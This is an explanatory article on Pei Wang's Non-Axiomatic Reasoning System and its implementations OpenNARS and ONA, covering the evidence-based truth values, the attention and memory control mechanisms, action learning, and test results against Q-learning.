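# OpenNARS, OpenNARS for Applications and the researchers trained in Pei Wang's NARS project

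## What is NARS, and who turned it into open-source software?

The Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System (NARS) is a design for a general-purpose reasoning program that Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University in Philadelphia, has been developing since the 1980s. He aims to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a machine that can handle problems in many domains, including ones its makers never thought of. Any program that follows the design counts as "a NARS". OpenNARS is the main open-source implementation, written mostly in Java. OpenNARS for Applications (ONA) is a separate implementation in C by Patrick Hammer and Tony Lofthouse.

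The design of NARS rests on Wang's definition of intelligence as the capacity to adapt under insufficient knowledge and resources. He gave this definition in his doctoral thesis, *Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System* (Wang, 1995), and *A Logical Model of Intelligence* (Wang, 2025) uses nearly the same words. In mathematical logic, by contrast, a theorem prover starts from axioms that no later evidence can overturn, and the theory behind it ignores the resources a proof needs as long as they are finite. Wang holds that everyday reasoning has no such axioms and cannot ignore its limited resources.

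Wang also distinguishes NARS from conventional machine learning. *A Unified Model of Reasoning and Learning* (Wang, 2021) describes conventional machine learning as a process with two phases: a learning algorithm turns training data into a model, and the model then performs the task. In a NARS, by contrast, each inference step both uses and changes existing beliefs, so reasoning and learning are the same activity.

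This definition is a choice of research target, so no experiment can show it to be right or wrong. It specifies the conditions a program must work under, but not how well it must perform. A program could satisfy it completely and still be poor at every task, so the test results matter separately from the theory.

### What the assumption requires of a program

Wang calls these working conditions the Assumption of Insufficient Knowledge and Resources (AIKR). A system under AIKR has finite capacity, works in real time and is always open to new tasks.

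The program has to forget because its memory has finite capacity. Hammer and Lofthouse, in *‘OpenNARS for Applications’*, distinguish relative forgetting, which lowers an item's rank so that the program selects it less often, from absolute forgetting, which deletes the item to free space. If the program deletes a belief that later turns out to matter, it must derive the belief again or receive it again from outside.

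Real-time work means that a new task can arrive while older ones are still open, and that an answer may lose value while the user waits. A NARS therefore cannot commit to finishing a long computation. It works in small steps that each take roughly constant time, which Hammer and Lofthouse write as O(1), meaning that the time does not grow with the amount of knowledge in memory. *The Conceptual Design of OpenNARS 3.1.0* (Wang, Hammer and colleagues, 2020) puts the upper limit for one call to the inference engine at the level of milliseconds. After any step, the program can leave a task for a more urgent one and may never return to it. A user who asks a question gets the best answer so far, and perhaps a better one later.

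Openness applies to the content of input as well as its timing. The program has to accept any sentence its formal language can express, even one that contradicts its current beliefs or sets a goal it has no method for reaching.

Under these conditions, the program has no fixed procedure for each type of problem. It chains together whatever small steps its current knowledge and time allow, so the same question may produce a different line of reasoning, and a different answer, the second time. This makes the software hard to check. According to the README in OpenNARS's *open-nars*, the archive of the original project, results are so sensitive to implementation details that "it is difficult to write robust tests".

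AIKR also allows different strategies for controlling what the system thinks about next. Wang and colleagues concede that no control strategy is optimal when the future is unknown, and they compare the reasonable ones to different personalities, each suited to some situations and not others. In 2020 they considered the language and the logic relatively stable, but the control mechanism was still under study. Much of the difference between OpenNARS and ONA is in that mechanism.

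### Narsese and the layers of the logic

A NARS receives and stores its knowledge in a formal language called Narsese. The simplest Narsese sentence joins two terms with an arrow that stands for inheritance, so that `<robin --> bird>` means roughly that robin is a special case of bird. The punctuation mark at the end tells the program how to treat the sentence:

- `<robin --> bird>.` is a statement, which the program adds to its beliefs.
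- `<?1 --> bird>?` is a question. The program looks for a term that fits in place of `?1`.
- `G! :|:` is a goal. `G` names an event that the program should bring about, and `:|:` marks the sentence as applying to the present moment.

The release notes for ONA, in OpenNARS's *Releases*, give a small example of a goal in use. The program receives the beliefs that the operation "right" leads to `G` when an object has brightness 0.4 and that "left" leads to `G` when the brightness is 0.1. It then receives a brightness reading of 0.3 and the goal `G`. It should execute "right", because 0.3 is closer to 0.4 than to 0.1.

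The English words in such sentences are there to help the reader. Inside the program, "robin" is a label whose meaning consists of its relations to other terms in the system's experience, so a program with only two facts about robins has a very limited concept of a robin.

The rules for deriving new sentences form the Non-Axiomatic Logic (NAL), which Wang built up in nine layers. NAL-1 covers inheritance statements and the basic rules of inference. Layers 2 to 4 borrow from set theory to build compound terms such as "yellow bird". NAL-5 lets whole statements serve as terms, so the program can reason about whether one statement implies another, and NAL-6 adds variables. Layers 7, 8 and 9 deal with time, operations the program can carry out, and how it monitors its own activity. The layers a version includes indicate what it can do. One that stops at NAL-6 can reason about categories and relations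 but cannot learn that an action produces a result.

Most of the basic rules take two statements with a term in common and derive a third. Wang's 2021 paper illustrates them with a bird called Tweety. Deduction goes from "robins are birds" and "birds are animals" to "robins are animals". Induction goes from "Tweety is a robin" and "Tweety is yellow" to "robins are yellow". Abduction goes from "Tweety is yellow" and "goldfinches are yellow" to "Tweety is a goldfinch". Classical logic accepts only the deduction, since the other two can lead from true premises to a false conclusion. NAL accepts all three and attaches to each conclusion a measure of how much evidence supports it.

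### Truth as an amount of evidence

The measure, or truth value, has two parts. Let w⁺ be the amount of positive evidence for a statement and w the total amount of evidence, positive and negative. Hammer and Lofthouse give the definitions as

frequency: f = w⁺ / w

confidence: c = w / (w + 1)

Frequency is the share of the evidence that is positive. Confidence depends only on how much evidence there is. The 1 in its denominator stands for the next unit of evidence, so confidence is the share of the total that present evidence will make up once that unit arrives. Confidence approaches 1 as evidence accumulates but never reaches it, so the logic has no axioms, in the sense that new evidence can always change a belief.

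For ranking beliefs and actions it helps to have one number, the truth expectation:

expectation = c × (f − 1/2) + 1/2

Suppose a program has seen four swans, three white and one black. The statement that swans are white then has a frequency of f = 3/4 = 0.75, a confidence of c = 4/5 = 0.8 and an expectation of 0.8 × 0.25 + 0.5 = 0.70. A fifth swan, also white, raises the frequency to 0.8, the confidence to 0.83 and the expectation to 0.75.

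The expectation simplifies to (w⁺ + 1/2) / (w + 1), which is the frequency the program would have if it had seen one extra case that was half positive and half negative. With no evidence, the value is one half. The program has to keep two numbers in memory because statements with the same expectation can change by different amounts when new evidence arrives. A statement with one positive case and no negative ones has an expectation of 0.75, the same as four white swans out of five. One more negative case would lower the first to 0.50 and the second to 0.64.

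When two independent bodies of evidence bear on the same statement, the revision rule adds them together. In Wang's Tweety example, each input fact has frequency 1.0 and confidence 0.9, which by the definitions above is equivalent to nine positive cases. A chain of deductions from three such facts concludes that Tweety is an animal, with frequency 1.0 but a confidence of only 0.73, or about 2.7 cases. Then another source denies that Tweety is an animal, with frequency 0 and confidence 0.9. Pooling the evidence gives 2.7 positive cases out of 11.7. Most of the evidence is now against the conclusion, so its frequency falls to 0.23, but its confidence rises to 0.92 because there is more evidence in total.

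The contradiction then lowers the frequency of the premises too. By the end of Wang's example, "birds are animals" has fallen to a frequency of 0.93, and even "robin is a kind of bird" is at 0.96. Beliefs formed by induction or abduction start out much weaker. From two input facts at confidence 0.9, either rule gives a conclusion at confidence 0.45, which represents less evidence than a single observed case.

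Revision goes wrong if the program counts the same observation twice. To guard against this, ONA gives every belief a "stamp", a set of identifiers for the inputs the belief depends on. It blocks any derivation whose premises have overlapping stamps. In ONA's sample output, statements typed without numbers get a frequency of 1.0 and a confidence of 0.9, so one typed sentence counts as much as nine observations. These default values are a convention, and they affect the conclusions drawn from such statements.

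### From the thesis to the current versions

Most of these ideas are older than the software now in use. Wang writes in the 1995 thesis that his 1986 master's thesis at Peking University already proposed almost all of them. He then joined a project to translate Douglas Hofstadter's *Gödel, Escher, Bach* into Chinese and wrote to Hofstadter, who arranged for him to join the research group at Indiana University. His doctoral thesis at Indiana describes NARS 3.0. By 2000 the program had become a Java applet, which Wang demonstrated at AAAI, a large American conference on artificial intelligence (Wang 2000, *Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System (Version 4.1)*). Users could type in their own examples and inspect the program's internal state as it ran. Wang was then director of research at the software company Webmind, and he came to Temple in 2001. His book *Rigid Flexibility* (2006) covers version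 4.3.

In *Implementations and Demonstrations*, Wang dates the open-source project, OpenNARS, to January 2008. Version numbering restarted when the code became public, so OpenNARS 1.5 is much later than NARS 4.1, and the recent OpenNARS 4 is unrelated to the NARS 4 in the applet.

Outside volunteers soon began to help. In February 2008 Joe Geldart of the University of Durham announced, in a mailing-list thread titled *Library-fication of OpenNARS*, that he had begun rewriting the program as a component other software could use. "Now I feel that this open source project is becoming real," Wang replied. Version 1.5 included many ideas from Geldart's branch, but the branch did not fit Wang's plans for layers 7 to 9, so he continued developing his own code. Another volunteer, Jean-Marc Vanel, worked on the interface and the tests.

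Version 1.5.7 implements NAL-1 to NAL-6, and Wang still recommends it to beginners. Its successor, 1.6.0, was the first to implement all nine NAL layers. According to Wang's *Selected Papers of Pei Wang*, Hammer, Lofthouse and Wang described version 1.7.0 at the AGI-16 conference in New York in July 2016. The project also presented version 2.0.0 there, a side branch rewritten in Clojure. The Java line continued to version 3.0.4, which Temple AGI Team's *NARS in a nutshell* lists as the stable release.

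Version 3.1, as described in its October 2020 design report, adds separate channels for different kinds of input and output, and buffers that hold and combine incoming events before they reach memory. Developers first built this architecture on 3.0.4. The README of a later attempt from OpenNARS shows that they then started again from 1.5.8, an older core without the upper layers.

Newer work at Temple is in Python. The OpenNARS page on GitHub lists a Python repository called OpenNARS-4. Bowen Xu, one of Wang's doctoral students, leads PyNARS, a Python implementation that uses OpenNARS 3.0.4 and the 3.1.0 design report as its references. Another student, Christian Hahm, wrote in May 2024 that the Temple team was putting its latest version into PyNARS. He was replying to Argon G's 2024 thread *The reference value of OpenNARS 1.5.8 compared to other versions*, and added that the features from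 NAL-7 upwards were still experimental and differed between versions. According to Argon G, PyNARS lacked layers 7 and 8 at that point.

ONA is separate from this sequence, as its developers did not branch it from the OpenNARS code. Its code repository dates from 16 February 2020, according to Ecosyste.ms' *OpenNARS-for-Applications*. Hammer and Lofthouse explain that some ideas in OpenNARS were incomplete, while applications needed the proven parts to work reliably. They combined the logic of OpenNARS with the sensorimotor abilities of ANSNA and the control model of ALANN, two earlier systems. ONA covers layers 1 to 8. The Java program has since sometimes been called "OpenNARS for Research" to distinguish it from ONA.

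ONA supported NAL-5 and NAL-6 poorly until version 0.9.0. The newest release on the project's page in December 2025 was version 0.9.3, with notes last updated on 23 April 2025. It adds reasoning about measured quantities, as in the brightness example. It also restricts some declarative inference (reasoning about facts rather than actions) because it had been interfering with sensorimotor performance. The developers intend to keep the restrictions until they find equally effective alternatives.

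### The people behind the software

Wang has been a teaching-track associate professor at Temple since 2008. Lofthouse works at the British company Reasoning Systems Ltd. The Temple AGI Team lists three doctoral graduates: Patrick Hammer (2021), Xiang Li (2021) and Peter Isaev (2025).

Hammer's dissertation presents ONA as a way to make agents more autonomous by letting them learn while they operate. It reports experiments with robots and two application projects.

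Li (2021), in *Functionalist Emotion Model in Artificial General Intelligence*, gave OpenNARS an emotion mechanism. Under AIKR, a program has limited time to divide among its tasks, and the emotion mechanism shifts resources towards urgent or important ones. Li compared the program's scores with and without emotion in an aircraft combat game, and calls the testing preliminary. The group is small, which shows in the acknowledgements, where Li thanks Hammer for answering every question about the OpenNARS code and Hahm for proofreading.

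In *Non-Axiomatic Reasoning and Causal Explorative System (NARCES)*, Isaev (2025) built an agent that combines MeTTa-NARS, a NARS written in the programming language MeTTa, with NACE, a program that learns cause and effect by exploring grid worlds.

In June 2026 the team page listed five current doctoral students: Hongzheng Wang, Mina Gabriel, Christian Hahm, Tangrui Li and Bowen Xu. Hahm began his own implementation, NARS-Python, in October 2020, modeling it on both OpenNARS and ONA.

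## How do OpenNARS and ONA choose what to think about and what to do?

OpenNARS and ONA use largely the same inference rules. But memory holds far more pairs of premises than either program has time to combine, so a program's conclusions depend on which pairs its control mechanism selects. OpenNARS draws items at random, favoring those with high priority, while ONA takes the highest-ranked items.

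### One working cycle in OpenNARS

OpenNARS organizes its memory around concepts. Each concept has a term as its name and gives access to the tasks and beliefs that the inference rules can use with that term. A task is a sentence the program is still working on: a new statement, a question or a goal. Temple University's *Memory and Control*, a page from Wang's course, divides the working cycle into six steps:

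1. Draw a concept from memory.
2. Draw a task from that concept.
3. Draw a belief from the same concept.
4. Apply every rule that fits the pair, which produces new tasks.
5. Put the concept, task and belief back with adjusted priorities.
6. Send the new tasks, and any input that has arrived, to the concepts they concern. If the cycle has improved on the best answer to a user's question, report the new answer.

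Temple University's *A General Theory of Intelligence Chapter 3. Inference System* uses the deduction about robins as an example. The program takes its task and belief from the concept "bird" and sends the conclusion, "robins are animals", to concepts including "robin" and "animal", where the program can use it in later cycles.

Both premises come from one concept, so they always share a term, and the program spends no time combining unrelated facts. It can still miss a useful conclusion if it never selects the right concept, task and belief together.

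The 3.1.0 design adds links from each concept to its tasks, and each link has its own priority. Wang and colleagues explain that the same task can therefore be urgent in one concept and marginal in another.

### Budgets and bags

Every item that competes for processing time has a budget of three numbers. Priority is its current rank among its competitors. Durability determines how slowly that rank declines, and quality sets the level at which the decline stops. If an item has a durability of 0.5, its priority falls from 0.8 to 0.4 after a fixed period and to 0.2 after another. In an example from Wang and colleagues, the priority of an item with the maximum quality of 1 never drops below 0.1. The program updates an item only when it puts the item back, because recalculating everything every cycle would take too long.

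Progress on a task also lowers its priority. The program multiplies the priority by 1 − h, where h is the task's "achieving level". For a question about whether a particular statement is true, h is the confidence of the best answer so far, so an answer at confidence 0.9 leaves the question with a tenth of its priority. The definition of h for goals appears to contain a mistake. Wang and colleagues set h to the difference between the expectation of the goal and that of the matching belief, which is zero when the two agree. A goal the program had already reached would then keep its full priority, although they intend it to lose priority.

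OpenNARS keeps competing items in a "bag", a store of fixed capacity. The chance of drawing an item is roughly proportional to its priority, so the program draws an item with priority 0.8 about eight times as often as one with priority 0.1. If a new item duplicates an old one, the program merges them and combines their priorities, which gives recurring items more time. If the bag is full, the program always removes the item with the lowest priority, rather than drawing one at random.

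OpenNARS can hold several versions of one belief, each with a different truth value based on different evidence. It keeps them in a small table that works as a deterministic priority queue, rather than in a bag. Wang and colleagues consider a bag unnecessary there because each request to the table is a single event, with no processing time to divide.

### Buffers and channels in the 3.1.0 design

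Earlier versions of OpenNARS sent all input through a single buffer. The 3.1.0 design gives each kind of input and output its own channel. One channel might accept typed Narsese, another might query a database, and a third might manage a set of sensors. Each channel converts what it receives into tasks. Conclusions from the inference engine pass through their own buffer, then compete with tasks from the channels in an overall buffer before reaching memory.

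A buffer is a bag with a time limit. By default it covers the present moment and the one before, and the program drops anything older without processing it. The program can combine two events in a buffer just because they happened close together. For example, it can turn a flash followed by a bang into the compound event "flash, then bang" and the implication that a flash leads to a bang. The rules that operate in memory could not make this connection because they need a shared term. Only implications formed this way create expectations whose failure counts as negative evidence.

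The program also has to divide its time between channels, buffers and memory. Wang and colleagues propose that it visit each in turn and repeat the work where recent tasks have had high priority. In their example, the program skips any of these units where the average priority is below 0.2 and repeats the work three times where it is above 0.9.

### The event-driven cycle of ONA

ONA first picks an event, and the event's term determines the concept, whereas OpenNARS first picks a concept and then a task inside it. An event is a statement or goal with a truth value, a time of occurrence and a priority. ONA keeps events in the "cycling events queue", a ranked list of fixed length. It takes events from the top, and when a new event arrives and the queue is full, it discards the one at the bottom.

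Hammer and Lofthouse describe a cycle of six steps:

1. Take the highest-priority events from the queue.
2. Process new observations, and form implications from the order in which events occurred.
3. Process new goals, which leads either to an action or to subgoals.
4. Combine the events from step 1 with related concepts of high priority to derive new events.
5. Lower the priority of concepts and of waiting events.
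6. Return the events from step 1 to the queue at reduced priority.

In step 4, the program adjusts a cut-off so that the number of concepts it consults stays close to a set figure. It uses a concept's recent or predicted belief if that belief's time is close enough to the event's, and otherwise uses the concept's general belief.

The cycle separates semantic inference, which uses layers 1 to 6 of the logic to classify and relate things, from sensorimotor inference, which uses layers 6 to 8 for time, prediction and action. Hammer and Lofthouse say this made the problems of each easier to see and avoided the complexity of handling both in one mechanism. The two are now less separate. According to the release notes from OpenNARS, version 0.9.0 can use semantic inference to derive new expectations about actions. For example, it might infer that an unfamiliar object with a door knob will open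 when pushed.

### What ONA attends to and what it forgets

An input event enters the queue with priority 1. The priority of a derived event is a product of four factors:

priority = context × truth expectation × parent priority × 1 / log₂(1 + complexity)

Context is the priority of the concept that supplied the belief or, if the program used an implication, the truth expectation of that implication. The separate truth expectation factor is that of the conclusion. Parent priority is the priority of the event that triggered the inference. Complexity is the number of parts in the conclusion. "Robins are animals" has three parts (two terms and the arrow between them), so its last factor is 1 / log₂(4) = 0.5.

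Suppose an input event with priority 1 meets a belief in a concept with priority 0.8, and the conclusion has three parts and an expectation of 0.905. The conclusion's priority is 0.8 × 0.905 × 1 × 0.5, or about 0.36. A second inference of the same kind from that conclusion produces an event with priority of about 0.13. Long chains of reasoning therefore fade quickly unless new input revives them. Hammer and Lofthouse intend this because it lets the program recover from a busy period and turn to new input.

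Concepts compete for storage on a different measure, usefulness:

raw usefulness = use count / (time since last use + 1)

The program rescales the result to lie between 0 and 1, which leaves the ranking unchanged, and deletes the lowest-ranked concept to make room. A concept used once, just now, has a raw usefulness of 1, so it would outlast one used 50 times but not for the last 99 time steps, which has 0.5. The rule protects new concepts, which have had no chance to build up a record, but it can delete knowledge that the program rarely uses, even if that knowledge has proved valuable many times. According to the release notes for version 0.8.7, a better treatment of usefulness significantly improved ONA's memory for facts.

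### Can a priority queue replace a bag?

In October 2020, Wang and colleagues, including Hammer, wrote that deterministic priority queues cannot replace bags. ONA, which Hammer and Lofthouse had presented the month before, uses priority queues for both events and concepts.

The objection depends on what priority means, and in OpenNARS it means a share of processing time. Work on a task has no natural end, so a program that always took the top item could return to it indefinitely and never process low-priority items. Priorities are also based on insufficient knowledge and may be wrong. An occasional random draw lets the system process a low-ranked item and possibly find it useful.

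ONA prevents the simplest kind of starvation by lowering an event's priority after each use. If each use halved the priority, an event that started at 1.0 would drop below one waiting at 0.1 after four uses, and ONA would then select the second event. When few new events arrive, ONA can work its way down the queue.

But if a new event arrives at priority 1 in every cycle, and the program takes one event per cycle, the event at 0.1 never reaches the top of the queue. Once the queue fills up, the program discards that event unused. Hammer (2022) writes in *Reasoning-Learning Systems Based on Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System Theory* that most events leave the queue this way. If the program instead drew from a bag holding one item at 1.0 and one at 0.1, it would pick the lower-priority item about once in eleven tries.

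A low-priority item is less likely to be drawn from a bag when the bag is crowded. Among a thousand items with priority 1.0, the item at 0.1 comes up about once in 10,000 draws, and OpenNARS also deletes the lowest-priority item when space runs out. Both OpenNARS and ONA lose potentially useful material, as any system under AIKR must. But OpenNARS sometimes selects a low-priority item while higher-priority ones remain, whereas ONA does so only after everything above that item has decayed.

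The single queue seems to have caused trouble for goals. A subgoal's priority includes its parent's priority as a factor, so goals far down a chain start at a disadvantage. Version 0.9.1 introduced a layered queue to balance resources among goals of different depths, an idea its developers took from Robert Wünsche's 20NAR1, another implementation of NARS. Hammer and Lofthouse had also left open how to balance input against derived events. They let input into memory first and acknowledged that this might not be the final solution.

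Neither the OpenNARS report nor the ONA paper compares the two selection methods in otherwise identical programs, so ONA's results cannot show which method is better. The queue probably does little harm in a game or on a robot, where old events soon stop mattering. It is riskier for a question whose answer depends on combining facts from long ago, because ONA uses such facts only if a selected event is related to their concept and that concept has a high enough priority at the time.

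### How ONA learns what an action does

ONA stores its knowledge of actions as procedural implications of the form (A, op) ⇒ B, which means that if event A occurs and the program then carries out operation op, event B follows. These rules do not include the current goal, so the program can use them for a new goal without relearning them.

The version that Hammer tested kept the latest 20 events in a sliding window. If A, op and B appeared there in order, the induction rule created the implication. To make this possible, the code that OpenNARS (2020) released adds each operation to the program's own input when executing it.

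Two events with frequency 1 and confidence 0.9 supply 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 units of evidence if no time passes between them. For each time step of delay, the program multiplies the earlier event's confidence by a decay factor. With a factor of 0.8, for example, five steps leave about a third of that confidence. The revision rule adds up the evidence from repeated observations.

Hammer compares the discount for delay to a technique in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from numerical rewards. Reinforcement learning programs must also work out which of several earlier actions deserves credit for a result. Their designers usually set how quickly new results change old estimates. In ONA, the speed depends on how much evidence a rule has accumulated, so rules with more evidence change more slowly.

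Failed predictions are harder to record, because the program would need a deadline after which to count the result as missing. ONA avoids setting one by adding a small amount of negative evidence to the rule as soon as A and op have occurred. If B then follows, the positive evidence outweighs this penalty. For example, a rule with four units of positive evidence and one of negative evidence has an expectation of 0.75. If the penalty is 0.1 units and a success adds 0.81, the expectation rises to 0.77 after a success and falls to 0.74 after a failure. The released code applies the penalty only when the rule's prediction is strong enough to pass a threshold.

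Because this method counts a success as much more evidence than a failure, the frequency of a learned rule overstates how often the action works. With the figures above, an action that succeeded half the time would end up with a frequency of about 0.80.

Hammer notes that later versions replace the sliding window with an explicit temporal inference block, and the OpenNARS wiki describes a time window that the program applies in concept memory. The change lets ONA learn from events it has derived as well as those it has received. For instance, it can learn that an action works on "a container" even if its sensors reported only "a box".

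### How ONA chooses an action

When ONA processes a goal G, it looks up the procedural implications that lead to G. The concept for G holds a limited number of them, ranked by expectation, so the program does not have to search all its knowledge for possible actions. It then calculates how desirable each operation is by applying deduction twice, first to the goal and the rule, and then to the result and the current event. The deduction formula is

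f = f₁ × f₂

c = f₁ × f₂ × c₁ × c₂

Suppose a rule (A, op) ⇒ G has f = 0.8 and c = 0.83, which is equivalent to four units of positive evidence and one of negative. The goal G and the current event A each have f = 1 and c = 0.9.

- Goal and rule: f = 1 × 0.8 = 0.8 and c = 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.83 = 0.60.
- That result and event A: f = 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 and c = 0.8 × 0.60 × 0.9 = 0.43.
- Expectation: 0.43 × (0.8 − 0.5) + 0.5 = 0.63.

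ONA executes the operation with the highest expectation if that expectation reaches the decision threshold. The released code sets the threshold's starting value from a configuration constant, and since version 0.9.0 users can change it while the program runs. In this example, ONA would act at a threshold of 0.6, but at 0.65 it would instead turn the preconditions of its rules into subgoals. *DriftScript* (Brady, 2026) records a case with a higher expectation, 0.79, in which DriftNARS, an offshoot of ONA, pressed a switch.

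The code also ranks specific rules above general ones. It uses a rule with variables, which covers many objects, only if no rule about the particular case reaches the threshold.

Subgoals let the program plan backwards from a goal to its present situation. In one of Brady's examples, the goal is to be inside a building. Unlocking the door requires a key, so having the key becomes a subgoal. The program picks up the key and then unlocks the door. Brady warns that longer plans may fail, depending on the number of cycles, the priority of the concepts and the threshold.

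The deduction formula adds a limit of its own. If every rule in a plan has f = 0.8 and c = 0.83, the expectation for the first action falls quickly as the plan gets longer:

| Actions in the plan | Frequency | Confidence | Expectation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.43 | 0.629 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.18 | 0.526 |
| 3 | 0.51 | 0.06 | 0.501 |
| 4 | 0.41 | 0.02 | 0.498 |

The program assigns an expectation of 0.5 to an action it knows nothing about, so with rules like these it can hardly plan beyond two actions. With rules that a user types in at the default values, f = 1 and c = 0.9, a plan of ten rules still has an expectation of 0.64. These figures leave out any discount for time, which version 0.8.8 removed from subgoals to allow deeper planning.

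A program without any rules cannot choose an action this way, so ONA sometimes carries out a random operation and observes the result, which is called motor babbling. Hammer's experiments used a rate of 20% or 30%, depending on the task. In the released code, the program drops the random action if its best rule exceeds a second threshold. If that threshold is higher than the one for decisions, the program can act randomly even when it has a rule good enough to act on. In an experimental branch called Curiosity, the program favors operations whose consequences it has learned the least about.

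Avoidance causes a different problem because NARS programs have often expressed "avoid being hurt" as the goal "not hurt". Xu (2026), in *Anti-Goal Reasoning*, shows how this can go wrong. Suppose pressing a button is usually followed by no hurt (f = 0.9), but pressing it while a light is on often leads to hurt (f = 0.7). A sensible agent would leave the button alone when the light is on and would have no reason to press it otherwise. But the program treats pressing as a way to achieve "not hurt", and because the first rule is stronger than the second, the program may press the button even when the light is on.

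Xu's solution is to give the logic anti-goals, a separate kind of sentence for events to avoid, and a "prevent" operation for cases where avoiding an event requires action. ONA's developers had already experimented with negative goals that block decisions, in a branch they listed with version 0.8.7. Xu also criticizes the formulas in the worked example. Wang's book on NAL does not specify how to calculate the desirability of a derived goal, and Xu argues that the functions OpenNARS and ONA use for this may lack a sound justification.

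## What have tests and practical applications shown?

Researchers have tested OpenNARS and ONA on small games, questions about simple scenes, street videos and simulated driving. The main results date from 2020 to 2023, before ONA 0.9.3. More recent work includes experiments with the successor system NACE and a 2026 benchmark for translation into Narsese.

### ONA's first tests

Hammer and Lofthouse introduced ONA in 2020 with a set of examples that all used the same default settings. One was Pong, in which the player moves a bat to meet a bouncing ball. ONA 0.8.1 played for 24 hours and hit 156.6 balls for every miss, a success rate of 99.4%. In an earlier test of the same length, OpenNARS 3.0.2 hit 2.5 balls for every miss, a success rate of 71%. ONA learned the game in less than ten seconds, while OpenNARS took two minutes and its performance fluctuated during the first three hours.

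The programs played different versions of Pong. ONA's ball moved about twice as fast, and ONA had a third operation, which stopped the bat. Hammer and Lofthouse consider ONA's version harder. Hammer's 2022 results partly support them, since ONA did worse at Pong with the stop operation than without it. ONA's improvement over OpenNARS is therefore probably real. But with one reported run per program, it is unclear how much the scores vary between runs, or which of ONA's many changes caused the improvement.

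The toothbrush problem tests planning from known facts. The program has to turn a screw without a screwdriver. The developers give it facts about various objects, their properties and their uses, including every fact the solution depends on, such as that plastic melts. It should work out that it can melt a toothbrush and reshape it into a tool. ONA consistently found this solution within 30 inference steps, while OpenNARS often needed 100,000 or more. The step counts probably overstate the difference in effort, because one step in ONA can combine more premises than one step in OpenNARS.

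In another example, ONA answered questions about drawn shapes. A neural network identified each shape and whether it was filled, and ONA received these descriptions and the shapes' relative positions. A user could then ask, for instance, what was to the left of the unfilled circle. Over ten trials, ONA answered 80% of the questions correctly within 50 inference steps. Each trial involved 200 Narsese events and took nine seconds. Hammer and Lofthouse do not say whether the errors came from the neural network or from the reasoning.

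ONA also observed a user activating two switches, then went to a third switch and activated it without help. This is a small case of generalization, because the program had to apply what it had learned about two switches to one it had never seen anyone use.

### Hammer's comparison with Q-learning

A stronger test is to compare ONA with an established learning method on the same task. Hammer chose Q-learning, a standard form of reinforcement learning that dates from 1989. A Q-learner keeps a table with one number for each combination of a state and an action. The number estimates how much reward will follow. After each action, the program updates the estimate:

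new estimate = old estimate + α × (reward + γ × best estimate in the next state − old estimate)

The learning rate α sets how far one result moves the estimate, and the discount factor γ sets how much future rewards count. Hammer's Q-learner also used eligibility traces, which pass part of each correction back to earlier actions.

Each method had ten runs of 10,000 steps on each task, with these average results:

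| Task | Measure | ONA | Q-learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space Invaders | Hits per shot | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| Pong with a stop action | Share of balls hit | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Pong without a stop action | Share of balls hit | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Grid robot | Food items collected | 91 | 87 |

ONA and the Q-learner are nearly equal except at Pong with a stop action. In the robot task, Hammer writes that ONA was slightly ahead at first and the Q-learner was slightly ahead at the end. However, ONA has the better final figures, possibly because of its early lead if the score is a running total.

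The tasks are very small. In Space Invaders, the program receives one of three observations (the enemy is to the left, to the right or aligned) and chooses among four actions, so the Q-learner's table has only 12 entries. Hammer designed these observations by hand, and neither program had to interpret a screen image. Hammer also switched off ONA's declarative inference to keep the comparison simple, so the results concern only its ability to learn actions.

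### Why the stop action hurt the Q-learner

In the version of Pong with a stop action, "left" and "right" set the bat moving, and it keeps moving until the program stops it. The program observes only whether the ball is to the left of the bat, to the right or aligned with it. If the ball is aligned and the program does nothing, a stationary bat will meet the ball, but a moving bat will slide past it. The Q-learner has one table entry for both situations, so its estimate mixes good and bad results.

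Q-learning assumes that the current state and action determine what is likely to happen next, which is called the Markov property. Here the outcome also depends on an earlier action, so the assumption fails. The Q-learner never learned to use "stop", while ONA learned to use it in seven of its ten runs.

A fuller description of the state would probably have closed much of the gap. If the state included whether the bat was moving left, moving right or standing still, the Q-learner would have nine states instead of three and could tell the two situations apart. Hammer did not test this, but checked the explanation by removing the stop action, and the Q-learner caught up. As Hammer acknowledges, removing the action also makes the game easier, so the result does not show that missing information was the only problem.

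There is some reason to think it was not. A good strategy is to move left when the ball is to the left, move right when it is to the right, and stop when it is aligned. Each choice depends only on the current observation, so the Q-learner's table could have represented this strategy. ONA had the same observations, and Hammer left longer sequences out of its rules to keep the comparison fair.

The Q-learner's settings may have made the strategy harder to learn. With γ at 0.1, a reward three steps away counts for a thousandth of an immediate one. The eligibility traces were multiplied by 0.08 at each step, so an action two steps back received less than 1% of a correction. Stopping the bat brings a reward only when the ball arrives, which may be many steps later. ONA could connect a result to any action among the latest 20 events. A Q-learner with a larger γ might have done better even without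 the extra information.

### Comparisons by researchers outside the project

Beikmohammadi (2022), in *NARS vs. Reinforcement learning*, compared ONA 0.9.1 with Q-learning on seven tasks from OpenAI Gym, a widely used collection of test environments. The study began as a course project at Stockholm University, where Hammer also worked. Neither method was better overall:

| Task | Feedback to the Q-learner | Better method |
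|---|---|---|
| CliffWalking: cross a grid beside a cliff | −1 per step, −100 for a fall | Q-learning |
| Taxi: collect and deliver a passenger | −1 per step, −10 for an illegal pickup or drop-off, +20 for delivery | Q-learning |
| Flappy Bird: fly through gaps between pipes | +1 per step survived | Q-learning |
| FrozenLake: cross ice without falling into a hole (two map sizes, each with normal and slippery ice) | +1 at the goal, otherwise nothing | ONA |

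The Q-learner outperformed ONA in all three tasks where it received feedback at every step. ONA received only an event when it completed the task. In FrozenLake, the only reward comes from reaching the goal, so both programs had the same information, and ONA did better. The results may therefore reflect the difference in feedback as much as the difference in learning methods.

In Flappy Bird, however, the Q-learner beat ONA despite receiving less information about the game. ONA received the horizontal and vertical distances to the next gap as separate parts of a label. The Q-learner received only the sum of their absolute values, which did not show whether the bird was too high or too low.

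On slippery ice, the agent moves in the intended direction only a third of the time and otherwise slides to one side. ONA learned to cross, but the Q-learner did not. Beikmohammadi concludes that the reasoning approach performs better when outcomes are uncertain. But the Q-learner's settings were poorly suited to this task. Its learning rate of 0.7 gave the latest result 70% of the weight in each new estimate, so a few unlucky slips could undo what it had learned. Its rate of random exploration fell from 100% to about 2% within 500 episodes, whether or not it had found a good route. Beikmohammadi acknowledges that the Q-learner might have succeeded with other settings.

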